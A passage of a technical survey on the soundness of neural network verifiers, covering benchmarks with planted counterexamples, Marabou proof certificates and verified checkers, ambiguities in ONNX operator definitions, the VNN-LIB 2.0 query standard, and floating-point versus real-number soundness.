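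When a reported counterexample is false, DelBugV treats the verifier that reported it as faulty and the other one as the reference. This is a weak point of the method, because a false counterexample doesn't prove the property, and the reference verifier's "holds" may also be wrong. The two verifiers can also swap roles during the simplification, if the faulty one starts to give correct answers and the other starts to give wrong ones. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers to make it even less likely.

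Comparing verifiers' results reveals no errors when none of the verifiers has a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou verifier's entry returned "holds" on every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other entrant could refute any of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

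Comparison also fails when verifiers share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used auto_LiRPA, so both inherited the pooling error.

### Planting counterexamples

SoundnessBench plants counterexamples, so it does not need a second verifier. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because most verifiers search for one first and attempt a proof only if the search fails. An easily found counterexample would never test the code that produces proofs.

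Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with two conflicting aims. For each chosen input $x_0$, they picked a random point near the edge of the box around it and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to classify the rest of the box correctly by searching for other misclassified points and adding them to the training data. Each new round of training tended to undo the previous ones, so they kept the points from up to 300 recent rounds. In a test on four small convolutional settings, training with only the newest points produced no hidden counterexamples.

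After training, they attacked every instance with a much stronger search of 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks, then discarded the instances where an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They added 260 instances without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

Three of the tested verifiers gave false "holds" verdicts. When branching on activations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly verified 10 of the 20 instances with average pooling. These failures revealed the error in auto_LiRPA, which its developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 30 instances in two vision transformers and one network with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the cause remains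 unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "holds" verdicts, but neither could handle the transformers.

Producing no false "holds" on the benchmark is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the input region and the bounds of the intermediate nodes by a chosen fraction. The first false "holds" appeared only when these were shrunk by between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the tool. Yet shrinking the input box by just over 2% already excludes the planted counterexamples, which lie close to its edge. In another experiment, the verifiers randomly skipped some of the parts created by branch and bound, and had to skip at least 38% of them before a false "holds" appeared. Smaller bugs probably stay hidden because the networks are hard to verify, so a verifier with a small bug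 still can't finish the proof and answers "unknown".

### A certificate for each case

Unlike these tests, proof production can establish that a particular "holds" verdict is correct, though only for one verdict at a time. The verifier records why the property is true in a form that a small separate program can check, regardless of how the verifier found the argument. Isac and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in 2022, using Marabou, which combines linear programming with case splits on ReLUs.

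The record is a tree whose root is the whole query and whose splits are the ones made by branch and bound. At each leaf, the linear constraints alone are contradictory, and the verifier attaches a certificate of the contradiction.

In the simplest possible leaf, the constraints require $x$ to be at least 1 and at most 0. Write the second constraint as $-x \ge 0$ and add it to $x \ge 1$. The left sides cancel, leaving

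$$0 \ge 1,$$

so no $x$ satisfies both. Sometimes the constraints need multiplying first. With $2x \ge 3$ and $x \le 1$, doubling the second and adding gives $0 \ge 1$ again. A result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradictory system of linear inequalities has multipliers that lead to such an obvious falsehood. The list of multipliers is the certificate. Finding it may take a sophisticated solver, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

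Marabou writes the linear part of a query as equations with 0 on the right-hand side, together with a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each variable $v_i$. Its certificate contains one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies the equations, adds them up to get $\sum_i c_i v_i = 0$, and computes the largest value that the left side can take within the bounds:

$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i.$$

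If this number is negative, the left side can never be 0 and the leaf has no solution.

The complete proof tree for the absolute-value network has three leaves. The variables $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1. The network adds the equation $f_1 + f_2 - y = 0$, and the negated property gives $y \ge 1.5$.

- If $x \le 0$, then $f_1 = 0$. The left side of the equation is at most $0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, a contradiction.
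- If $x \ge 0$ and the second ReLU outputs 0, the left side is at most $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, again a contradiction.
- If $x \ge 0$ and the second ReLU passes its input through, then $f_1 - x = 0$ and $f_2 + x = 0$. Subtracting both from the first equation leaves $-y = 0$, whose left side is at most $-1.5$.

The checker confirms these three calculations and verifies that each split covers all cases. It would reject the tree if it had a leaf for $x \le 0$ but no proof for $x \ge 0$.

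The verifier can safely find the multipliers in rounded arithmetic. Suppose that in the last leaf it stores 0.999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for subtracting $f_1 - x = 0$. The sum becomes $0.001 f_1 - 0.001 x - y = 0$, and its left side is still at most $0.001 - 1.5 = -1.499$. An inaccurate multiplier can make the checker reject a true statement but not accept a false one, provided that the checker's own arithmetic is correct.

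### Proving the checker correct

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can have the same two kinds of error as a verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language combined with a theorem prover, which let them run the checker and reason formally about the same code. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment of values satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints of the query. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length, so the checker doesn't round.

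The proof of the theorem follows the structure of the tree. At a leaf, any solution would make the multiplied constraints add up to at least 0, but the certificate shows that the sum is negative, so no solution exists. At a split, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution of the parent query also solves one of its two cases, so if neither case has a solution, the parent has none either. The theorem doesn't need the harder half of Farkas' lemma, which says that a certificate exists whenever the constraints have no solution. If the verifier fails to supply a certificate, the checker rejects the proof.

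Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. They used the 456 proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and both the new checker and the original accepted all of them. Average times per query were as follows.

| Step | Collision avoidance | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
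| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker is roughly 8,000 times slower than the original on the first network and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. Taking 25 seconds per query is acceptable for a safety-critical controller that needs verifying once. But the networks are tiny, and the proofs left out a technique that Marabou needs for larger networks.

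### Lemmas and the size of proofs

That technique derives tighter bounds from the ReLUs themselves. If $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $f$ is at most 5, then $b$ is also at most 5, because ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged. This step, called a bound-tightening lemma, can fix the state of a ReLU and avoid a case split. But it isn't a linear combination of the equations, so a Farkas certificate alone can't justify it. The proof must contain a certificate for the bound on $f$ and then apply a separate rule for ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules in Imandra but had not yet proved them sound, so they switched the lemmas off for their experiments.

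Linear bound propagation would need similar rules. Adding upper lines, as in the earlier proof for the absolute-value network, is easy to certify, but each line also needs a proof that it lies on or above ReLU over the whole interval. A checker for such proofs is sound only if its rule for every operator is sound.

Marabou records every lemma as it derives it, including those the final proof never uses, which makes proofs very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the unnecessary lemmas. When the verifier finishes a leaf, the program marks the lemmas that produced the bounds used in the leaf's certificate. It then does the same for the certificates of those lemmas, working back to the original query. The verifier can delete an unmarked lemma once it has finished the part of the tree where the lemma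 applies.

A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but doesn't need. Suppose the checker's sum at a leaf is −2, and a lemma lowered an upper bound from 1 to 0 for a variable with coefficient 1. Restoring the old bound raises the sum to −1, which is still negative, so the proof works without the lemma. The program can keep dropping lemmas as long as the sum stays below 0.

Isac and colleagues tested several versions on six sets of benchmarks. The table gives averages for a version that preferentially drops lemmas that depend on many others. Proof size is the number of certificates, counting both leaves and lemmas.

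| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.37 s | 8.15 s | +8.4% |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.77 s | 2.77 s | +20.2% |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.47 s | 365.32 s | +10% |
| Maxpool and leaky ReLU | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.67 s | 1.89 s | −1.4% |
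| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7.3% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.89 s | 0.97 s | +8.1% |

On the image classifiers, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds on average. Checking the proof took longer than finding it before minimisation, and about a quarter of the finding time afterwards.

Memory was an even bigger obstacle. Without minimisation, Marabou solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on the other 57. Removing only the unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures. Marabou then solved 151 queries within the limit of five hours each and ran out of time on the other 29. The three verifiers that decided every ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 competition had a much shorter time limit, but they ran on machines with many more processors and didn't have to produce proofs. The specifications differed somewhat,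 but the difference in performance may explain why the competition hasn't yet made proofs compulsory.

Isac and colleagues measured checking times with Marabou's original floating-point checker, so the large proofs lack the guarantee that Imandra provides. One ACAS Xu query either failed the check or ran out of memory, depending on the version, and they suspect numerical instability. Marabou also produces no proofs for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because it approximates them.

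### What the checker takes as given

Even the Imandra theorem applies only to the query that the checker receives. The checker never reads the ONNX file, so it cannot check whether the equations describe the right network. Suppose a translator loses the minus sign in the absolute-value network, so that both ReLUs receive $x$. On the region $[-1, 0]$ the translated network outputs 0, and Marabou can prove that its output is at most 0.5. The proof is correct and the checker will accept it, but the original network outputs 1 at $x = -1$.

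The same applies to the bounds Marabou computes before the search begins. It propagates the input region through the network to get a range for every node, and these ranges become part of the query. If a range is too narrow, it can exclude a real counterexample, and the checked proof then covers only the remaining values. Proof checking would not catch a mistake like auto_LiRPA's pooling error at this stage.

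Running the original network on sample inputs, as ACT does to test its bounds, catches many such errors. Apart from small rounding differences, the values at the nodes should satisfy every constraint of the query except possibly the negated property. In the example with the lost sign, the input −1 is enough to reveal the error, because the second ReLU outputs 1 in the network and 0 in the query.

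Desmartin and colleagues plan to go beyond testing with a certified compiler, with a proof that it correctly translates properties from a high-level specification language into queries. To cover the network itself, the proof would also need a precise definition of what the model file computes.

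## What function a model file denotes

Two graphs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input in a stated set. Proving equivalence requires knowing which function each file describes. An ONNX file contains operator names, connections and weights, and documentation written mostly in English defines what the names mean.

### Operators described in English

ONNX's documentation page for convolution, *Conv*, summarises the operator in one sentence, saying that it takes an input tensor and a filter and computes the output. Cordeiro and colleagues quoted this sentence as an example of missing mathematics, and it is still there in version 22 of the operator. The page covers tensor shapes, padding and step size in some detail but gives no formula.

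ONNX's description of convolution can be misread. In mathematics, a convolution reverses the order of the weights before multiplying, while neural network libraries normally don't. With weights (1, 0, −1) and pixels (5, 2, 3), the library convention gives 5 − 3 = 2 and the mathematical one gives −5 + 3 = −2. The page's worked examples don't show which convention applies, because they all use a grid of nine ones, which is the same in either order. Implementers get it right because they know what PyTorch does. Cordeiro and colleagues note that other ONNX descriptions, including the one for Add, refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. Part of the definition therefore depends on software that ONNX doesn't control.

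ONNX defines some operators more strictly than others, as graphs of simpler operators, which it calls functions. A runtime may still use its own faster implementation of these operators, and the simplest operators are defined only by their written descriptions.

Other uncertainties concern the file as a whole. If a name appears among both the initializers and the graph's inputs, the stored value is, under the ONNX specification, a default that a runtime may let the caller override. If a weight matrix is listed this way, the file describes a function of both the matrix and the network's usual input, and a verifier that treats the matrix as constant proves a result for the default matrix only. A file can also import operators from outside the standard set. The specification provides for documents that define such operators, but says that no known implementation processes those documents. Even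 a validated model may contain nodes that do not adhere to the specification, according to ONNX's security documentation.

### The same name in another opset

ONNX had published 18 opsets by 2023, adding 149 operators and making 217 updates to existing ones, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). An update can change the function an operator computes, but it can also be harmless. For example, version 22 of Conv differs from version 11 mainly in accepting one more number format.

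Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by computing

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Versions of ONNX's *Softmax* differ in which entries of a multidimensional tensor are normalised together. By default, version 11 keeps the first dimension separate and normalises over all the others together, whereas version 13 normalises over the last dimension only. For a 1 × 2 × 2 tensor of zeros, version 11 returns four values of 1/4 and version 13 returns four values of 1/2. The property that no output exceeds 0.3 therefore holds under version 11 but not under version 13, although the node has the same name and the same (empty) list of settings in both files. The two versions agree on an ordinary matrix, so a test on a simple classifier would not reveal the difference.

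daquexian (2020), in *Update softmax family ops behavior to align with other frameworks (fix #2289)*, proposed changing Softmax to match TensorFlow and PyTorch. The change seems to conflict with the ONNX specification's rule that a stable operator's meaning must not change in later opsets. The rule makes sense only if Softmax 11 and Softmax 13 count as two operators that share a name. A tool that raises a file's opset number must therefore check that each node still computes the same function, and rewrite any node that doesn't.

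The documentation sometimes doesn't make clear whether an update changed what an operator computes. For example, Conv has a setting that chooses the padding automatically. In the version 1 description, the output should have the same size as the input. In version 11, the output size is the input size divided by the stride, rounded up. For an image 5 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the output width is 5 under version 1 and 3 under version 11. The update may only have corrected a careless description, but anyone who wants to prove that two files from different opsets are equivalent has to find out whether the computation changed.

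### The implementation gap

These ambiguities matter for verification because the verified file is usually a translation. Extending a proof about the exported network $f^*$ to the trained network $f$ requires a further premise about how the two are related, and ONNX offers no translation back from $f^*$ to $f$ that could help establish it. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap. They don't count the publications that take the premise for granted, but several of these researchers develop well-known verifiers and know the literature well.

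The examples of unreliable conversion come from the way developers add support for new kinds of layer. They have to write a new bounding rule for a verifier based on bound propagation, or the encoding, simplification and satisfiability check for one based on SMT. ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero) and the absolute value all consist of two straight pieces and need almost the same code, yet developers typically write a separate module for each, and any of these modules can contain a mistake. These examples are mainly about verifiers interpreting a network, so they provide little evidence of how often exporters write a wrong file.

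Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across whole image recognition pipelines, including the camera. These figures show that machine learning is hard to reproduce, but they don't measure how much an exported file differs from the original model.

A model file may omit part of the computation. Programs often rescale or resize an image before passing it to the network, and convert the output into a decision afterwards. If $e$ is the first conversion and $u$ the second, the program computes $u(f(e(x)))$, and a proof about the whole program requires a proof about $e$ and $u$ as well as one about $f$. For example, suppose $e$ divides pixel values between 0 and 255 by 255. If the exporter leaves this step out of the file, changing a pixel by 8 changes the file's input by 8/255.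 If the exporter includes it, the file's input changes by 8. A query that uses 8/255 with the second file covers a region 255 times too narrow in every direction, so the verifier may well return a "holds" result that is correct but nearly useless.

### How much a definition has to specify

A formula for every operator is enough for a proof in real arithmetic, but a statement about the running program needs more detail. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of description for networks in aircraft, where developers have to show that the installed model preserves the properties of the trained one. Each level includes the ones before it.

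| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | A formula for each operator, on real numbers or integers |
| SL1 | The number format, and the result when a value doesn't fit into it |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | The hardware unit for each operation, where intermediate results are stored, and the rounding rule |

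SL3 depends even on the compiler. A processor may keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits and round it only if the compiler has to move it to memory.

An ONNX file specifies the number format of its tensors, which belongs to SL1, but not the order of additions within a node, which belongs to SL2. For Conv, the documentation lacks even the SL0 formula. Softmax has a formula, but a program that followed it literally would fail one of ONNX's own examples, which has scores from 10,000 to 10,003. In single precision, $e^x$ is too large to represent once $x$ exceeds about 88.7, so the program would divide infinity by infinity. Implementations avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores, which doesn't change the result in real arithmetic because the extra factor cancels. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that such details appear only in low-level source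 code.

Valot and colleagues call an implementation bit-accurate if it returns exactly the same outputs as the trained model on a given dataset. This is a demanding test, but it covers only the inputs in that dataset.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the network theory

A query language for verifiers inherits all these problems, since its queries are about ONNX files. Roy and colleagues set out the foundations of VNN-LIB 2.0 in May 2026, and identify four shortcomings of version 1.0:

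- It had no formal syntax, so developers implemented incompatible variants of the language.
- It could express properties of only one network, with one input and one output.
- It had no types, so a query could not indicate whether its numbers were real or floating-point.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning no precise rule that turns a query into a mathematical problem. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier, or a tool that generates or simplifies queries, is correct.

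The obvious way to fix the last of these would be to define the meaning of every ONNX operator within VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues decided against this because the operators have no formal definitions and change with each opset. Instead, they list what any definition of a model format would have to supply, and call a complete set of these items a network theory:

- the number types, such as float32 (single precision), and the set of values that each one contains
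- the models, the types and shapes of their inputs and outputs, and a way to refer to tensors inside them
- a function that assigns to each model, and to each tensor in it, the mathematical function that computes that tensor
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic for each number type
- a rule that determines when two models have the same structure.

VNN-LIB 2.0 refers only to these items, much as a program can call a library through its interface without depending on the library's internals. Each ONNX opset would have its own network theory. The query doesn't name the opset, so the verifier has to read it from the model file, and should report an error if it receives several files with different opsets. Re-exporting a network with a newer opset can therefore turn the same query into a different mathematical problem, as in the Softmax example.

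With a network theory in place, the earlier definition of a satisfiable query becomes precise. Let $A$ be the query's assertions and $M$ the model files that the user supplies. The query is satisfiable if

$$\exists X:\ \text{every assertion in } A \text{ is true when the models in } M \text{ receive the input } X.$$

To evaluate an assertion for a given $X$, one looks up the function the theory assigns to each model, computes the declared outputs, and substitutes them into the assertion.

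The definition is complete only if the network theory is complete, and ONNX still has no formal semantics on which to base that theory. VNN-LIB 2.0 separates the two problems by giving the query language a precise meaning relative to any given definition of the operators. That definition can be improved later without requiring a new query language.

A query can also constrain the wrong inputs in a model file. VNN-LIB matches inputs by their order in the file, and the type checker compares only their number types and shapes. If a network has separate inputs for the speeds of two aircraft and a new export swaps them, the query still passes the type checker, but its limits apply to the wrong aircraft.

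### One query with two number types

The network $(2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$, used earlier to show how rounding can mislead a verifier, also shows how much the number type can matter. Written as two Add nodes, it leaves no doubt about the order of operations. The property is that the output is at least 0.5 for every input between 0.75 and 1. The query negates it (again without the version line):

```
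(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.75))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<  Y[0] 0.5))
```

With `float32`, $X$ ranges over single-precision numbers and the nodes compute in single precision. The sum $2^{24} + x$ rounds to $2^{24}$ for every input in the range, so the output is always 0. Every input therefore satisfies the query, and the verdict is "violated".

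The second query differs only in its declarations:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.75))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<  Y[0] 0.5))
```

Now $X$ ranges over all real numbers and the additions are exact, so the output equals the input and is never below 0.75. The query is unsatisfiable, and the verdict is "holds". Both verdicts are correct for their queries, but a program that runs this network in single precision will violate the property every time.

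Roy and colleagues allow `real` so that the standard does not exclude the many existing verifiers that reason about real numbers. By writing `real`, the query's author explicitly permits this reasoning and accepts that the result may be unsound for the executed network. A query has to use `real` for all its tensors or for none. Allowing `real` also gives developers time to move towards floating-point verification. But the person who relies on the verdict may not have written the query, so a report of a "holds" verdict should state the number type.

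Formally, a `real` query uses a second network theory, which keeps the model files but replaces their number types with `real`. This theory needs its own function that interprets each model over the real numbers. Using `real` removes rounding but doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the operators, so someone still has to supply that interpretation, including the right version of Softmax.

### Queries about several networks

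Some properties involve more than one run of a network. For example, a network with one input is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output. In version 1.0, checking this meant building a new ONNX file with two copies of the network and a node that subtracts one output from the other. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then not a file that runs in deployment. Someone has to show that both copies match the original, and a verifier that treats them as unrelated networks can't reuse the bounds of one for the other.

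Version 2.0 can state the property about the original file:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (>  B[0] D[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` means that `f` and `g` are the same model file, not just that they compute the same function.

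The alternative, `isomorphic-to`, means two models have the same graph structure, though their weights and number types may differ. Roy and colleagues intend it for comparing a network with a retrained or quantised version (stored in a smaller number format). Like `equal-to`, it helps the verifier reuse information about one network when verifying the other.

Neither declaration means that two different files compute the same function. A network that computes $2x$ and one that computes $3x$ can be isomorphic, although they agree only at 0. Conversely, the graph $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the same function as a single absolute-value node, but the two graphs are neither equal nor isomorphic. The same is true of many graph rewrites. For example, folding a batch normalisation into the layer before it removes a node, so the new graph can't be isomorphic to the old one even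 if the function is unchanged. To check whether two such networks agree, the query's author has to declare both without either keyword and assert that they receive the same input and return different outputs.

Version 2.0 also lets a query constrain a tensor inside the network, identified by its name in the ONNX file. This is useful for studying intermediate results, but it ties the query to one form of the graph. If a rewrite merges the node that produces the tensor into another node, the query no longer matches the file.

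### The state of the standards

Roy and colleagues also wrote the syntax, type system and semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda, a programming language whose type checker can check mathematical proofs. This forces the definitions to fit together and exposes ambiguities that are easy to overlook in a standard written in prose. It gives developers of existing verifiers a formal statement to prove, but doesn't prove anything about those verifiers. The definitions could also be a starting point for a certified compiler of the kind Desmartin and colleagues plan.

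The standard has a parser and type checker in C++ for everyday use, with versions for Python and Julia. In their May 2026 paper, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting version 2.0, and that the 2026 competition would use benchmarks written in it. A VNN-COMP tutorial programme lists both versions 1.0 and 2.0 as benchmark formats. Support may remain partial for some time, because the standard lets a verifier declare that it accepts only queries about a single network.

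Progress on the operators themselves is slower. A working group formed in 2024 to develop SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX that would give a subset of the format a precise meaning. Roy and colleagues report that the group had not announced a release date as of 2026. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, Jenn presented the group's method and initial results, and said it aims to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard.

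*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, gives an idea of what such definitions could look like. It is a collection of code and proofs that accompanies a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium, and it covers a small set of operators, including addition and the sigmoid. Its developers first describe each operator in words, formulas and examples. They then write a mathematical definition in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct, and a second version that works step by step on arrays in memory. A proof shows that the step-by-step version conforms to the mathematical definition, and Why3 then generates C code from the step-by-step version.

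With definitions like these, a claim that two graphs are equivalent would have a fixed meaning for the operators they cover. This collection can still describe only very simple networks, and its one example is a logistic regression.

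## Real-number proofs and floating-point execution

The `real` query about $(2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$ produced a correct proof about a function that the single-precision program doesn't compute. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness, and this proof has only the first. A verifier is theoretically sound if it answers "holds" only when the property is true of the network in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if it does so only when the property is true of the network as it executes, with its precision, rounding and order of operations.

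A deployed network may not even be a function in the mathematical sense, because one input can lead to several outputs if parallel hardware changes the order of addition between runs. Let $F(x)$ be the set of all outputs that the deployed network may return for the input $x$. Theoretical soundness is the earlier definition of soundness, with $f$ as a function on real numbers. Practical soundness means

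$$V(f, P, Q) = \text{holds} \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y) \text{ for every } x \text{ with } P(x) \text{ and every } y \in F(x).$$

Here $x$ ranges only over inputs that the number format can represent. If the machine always uses the same order, $F(x)$ contains a single output, but that output can still differ from the exact output $f(x)$.

Soundness for real arithmetic and soundness for floating-point execution don't imply each other. For inputs between 0 and 1, the single-precision program for $(2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$ always returns 0. A verifier that reports that the output never exceeds 0.5 is therefore correct about the program but wrong about the real-number function, which returns $x$. The more common concern is that a property proved for the real-number function fails in the program, because most verifiers reason about real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point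 Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### One sum with three possible results

The exact value of $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ is 2. A single-precision program that adds from left to right also gets 2, because the format can represent the intermediate results 2 and 16,777,218 exactly. If the program instead adds $2^{24}$ to the first 1 before adding the second, the result rounds to $2^{24}$, adding the other 1 gives $2^{24}$ again, and the subtraction leaves 0.

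Four numbers can be added two at a time in 15 ways, ignoring swaps of the two sides of an addition. Nine of these ways give 2, four give 1 and two give 0. A machine that may choose any order can therefore output 0, 1 or 2.

Interval analysis rounds its bounds outwards where necessary, but no step of this sum needs rounding when the terms are added from left to right, so the analysis returns the interval $[2, 2]$. This is theoretically sound because the interval contains the exact value, and it also contains the result of a single-precision program that adds in the same order. It doesn't contain 0 or 1, so a verifier could use it to prove that the output is at least 1.5, with a margin of 0.5, even though a machine that added in another order would violate that property.

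If the verifier happened to add $2^{24}$ to the first 1, outward rounding would give $[0, 4]$, which contains all three results. Extra precision doesn't help either. In double precision every order gives exactly 2, so a double-precision verifier returns $[2, 2]$, which excludes two of the single-precision results.

Szász and colleagues use this kind of discrepancy to prove that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound in general. Outward rounding accounts for errors in the verifier's arithmetic but not for those in the network's execution, which may use a different order of operations and a different precision.

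Trying every order of addition is infeasible, because ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways and a neuron in an image classifier often adds hundreds of products. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is considerably harder to achieve computationally than theoretical soundness. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. No configuration was practically sound on the two hardest tests. Since these networks were made to mislead verifiers, the result describes the worst case and doesn't indicate how often a verdict on an ordinary network is wrong.

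### The first refuted proofs

Five years earlier, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had found counterexamples to verification results for networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just verify that the network was robust around it. Near the boundary of the verified region, they found an image that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had supposedly proved that none existed.

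Jia and Rinard found counterexamples for five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They had to find separate counterexamples for each implementation because each rounds differently. One of them uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In another experiment, Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most one millionth, and the outputs fluctuated irregularly. No ReLU switched between passing its input through and returning zero, so the fluctuation came from rounding alone.

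They concluded that a verifier has to model floating-point arithmetic, exactly or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network, and that ad hoc patches can't fix the problem. For example, requiring every proof to have a margin of at least 0.000001 may be enough for one network but far too little for another with larger intermediate values.

The darkened images are a special case, however. MIPVerify is complete, so its result changes almost exactly where the real-number network stops being robust, and Jia and Rinard looked for images at that point. Most images aren't so close to it, and many verifiers use looser bounds that leave some margin for numerical error.

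### How often ordinary networks are affected

Murray examined a method with a lot of such room. Lipschitz-based certification uses a number $L$ that limits how fast the outputs can change. For an input $x$ with predicted class $i$, define the lead over another class $j$ as

$$m(x) = f(x)_i - f(x)_j.$$

(Murray calls this difference the margin.) $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the lead if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the lead by more than $Ld$, where $d$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The network is then robust within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ if, for every other class,

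$$m(x) > L\epsilon.$$

If the predicted class leads by 2, with $L = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, its lead can fall by at most $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, so it stays ahead by at least 0.8. Once $L$ is known, checking an image takes one run of the network and one comparison per class.

The certifier calculates $L$ by multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Because ReLU never increases distances, the product is a valid constant, though often a loose one. In the absolute-value network, both matrices have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$, although the smallest valid constant for $|x|$ is 1. Since $y = 0$ at $x = 0$, $L = 2$ guarantees only that $y$ is at most 2 on $[-1, 1]$, the same inconclusive bound that plain intervals gave.

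Murray found that rounding errors can invalidate a certifier's guarantees despite this much caution, which could plausibly have absorbed them. The certifier, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray published in 2025, calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of its correctness in real arithmetic. The three networks run in single precision and classify MNIST digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. Murray ran a search that started from test images but could move to any nearby point, and stopped it after it found 30 counterexamples for each network. In each case, the certifier had declared an input robust, but the running network classified another input within the certified distance differently.

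The certified distances were tiny in single precision, from about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. They ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic, and from $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in double precision. The method's conservatism therefore does not make it practically sound in any of these formats, but these counterexamples have little practical importance in single precision.

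Users of such a certifier would normally ask about unmodified test images, at distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three networks. For each certified test image, Murray searched for another image within that distance that the running network classified differently, and found none. Rounding errors could refute such a verdict only if they exceeded both the margin by which the image passed the check and the amount by which $L\epsilon$ overestimates the true change. In these networks the errors are very small and most images pass by a wide margin. Because the search was incomplete, this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the verdicts hold for the running networks.

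In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from two benchmarks of the 2022 VNN-COMP into C programs and replayed the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had found. Of 208 properties with a known violation, 206 were still violated in single precision. For the other two, none of the known counterexamples still worked. This test covers only "violated" verdicts, but it also suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer for an ordinary network.

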